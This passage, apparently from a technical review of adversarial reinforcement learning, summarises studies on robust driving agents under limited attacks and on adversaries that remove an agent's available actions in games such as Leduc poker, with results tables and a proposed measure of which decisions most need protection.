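| CARRL | 0 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 38.7 | 10.98 |

CARRL is far safer at the two lower limits, but its protection weakens sharply at the limit of 0.07. It also drives 15% more slowly than PPO when nobody attacks. Slower driving probably explains part of the improvement but not all of it, because at 0.07 SAC_Lag drove at almost the same speed as CARRL (11.42 m/s against 11.28) and still crashed much more often.

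Wei and colleagues also trained a version of CARRL against an attacker with no limit on the number of attacks. The version trained on limited attacks did better both without attacks and under limited ones. Under unlimited attacks, it had 26.83% fewer collisions but completed slightly fewer turns. Wei and colleagues suggest that constant attacks during training leave the car with too little experience of normal driving. The comparison supports limiting attacks during training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's own reward, because both versions used it.

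*Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, makes a different argument for giving the attacker its own reward. In a zero-sum game, the attacker may stop improving, and the robot then adapts too closely to a weak opponent. The attacker therefore receives reward for causing safety failures as well as for lowering the robot's return.

### Removing actions instead of changing them

A broken motor may remove one of the agent's options without forcing it to take any particular action. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, May 2026) studies an adversary that removes actions before the agent chooses. The agent sees only the remaining actions, and there is always at least one.

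Removing one action is usually milder than an override. At the edge in cliff walking, an override can send the agent off the cliff, whereas an agent that can't step right can still go up and around with two extra moves. A removal reduces the agent's return by the difference between the best action and the second best, but an override can reduce it by the difference between the best and the worst. If there are only two actions, these reductions are the same.

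An agent can also plan around removals that it knows about. In the two-route problem, an agent that knows "forward" is missing on the ledge takes the detour and gets 8, the worst result that any single removal can force on it. An agent that doesn't expect the removal takes the ledge, has to go sideways and gets −100. With two removals, the adversary can take away both "detour" at the start and "forward" on the ledge, and then no plan helps.

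Kujur's experiments use self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against itself. The adversary restricts only one side, the victim, and usually removes one action in each situation it targets. The players learn under the current restrictions for 500 games, then one update makes the restrictions more harmful, and the cycle repeats. In principle, the adversary looks for the restrictions that leave the victim worst off after the victim has adapted to them.

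Most of the tests use versions of Leduc poker, a small card game with three actions. The table shows the victim's average result per hand when it learns with DQN. A situation is everything the victim knows when it acts, such as its own card and the bets so far.

| Situations the victim can face | Nothing removed | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
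| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

Kujur emphasises that the ratio of losses from learned removal to those from random removal grows from 2.2 to 4.8 as the game gets larger. Most of that growth occurs between the two smallest games, where random removal becomes much less harmful, and the ratio barely changes after that. The choice of targets clearly matters, though. When both kinds of removal affected the same number of situations in the smallest game, the victim lost 2.32 per hand to learned removal and 1.03 to random removal.

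The results were similar in a small chase game on a grid, where the victim's average reward fell from 0.70 to 0.04 with random removal and to −0.58 with learned removal. Always removing "up" did no harm, because the victim found other routes. In a game about collecting resources, learned removal was only slightly worse for the victim than random removal.

Kujur also finds that a learned adversary that removes actions does four times as much damage as one that replaces the chosen action, and argues that replacement leaves the agent's ability to choose intact. But this comparison used Kuhn poker, which has only two actions per decision, so an adversary free to replace every action could force the same moves as one that removes actions. The difference in damage must therefore come from how the replacing adversary was trained or restricted.

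In Leduc poker, continuing to train under the removals makes the victim's results worse. A normally trained victim averages 0.05 per hand without removals, −0.58 when the removals begin only after training, and −2.65 if it keeps learning under them. The opponent learns too, and it can exploit a player with fewer options. Learning about the missing actions should help in a problem without an opponent, as it does in the two-route problem.

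Two simple defences had little success. Without any defence, the victim lost 2.45 per hand. Training with randomly missing actions reduced the loss to 1.82, but these figures are uncertain enough that the true improvement could be small. Training on a set of fixed random restrictions didn't help, and the victim lost 2.64 per hand.

Kujur suggests protecting the decisions where a removal would do the most harm, which depends on how often the agent reaches the decision and how much worse its forced action is than its best one:

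$$\Pr(\text{reach } s)\,\big[Q(s,a_{\text{best}})-Q(s,a_{\text{forced}})\big].$$

This measure resembles the gap between the best and worst actions that determines the loss in a PR-MDP. For an agent that takes the ledge, the measure is 110 on the ledge and 0 on the detour, so the designer should provide a second way to move forward on the ledge. In Kuhn poker, an attack that chose its targets by this measure did slightly more damage than the learned attack, but the difference was within the margin of error. Kujur didn't test the measure as a defence.
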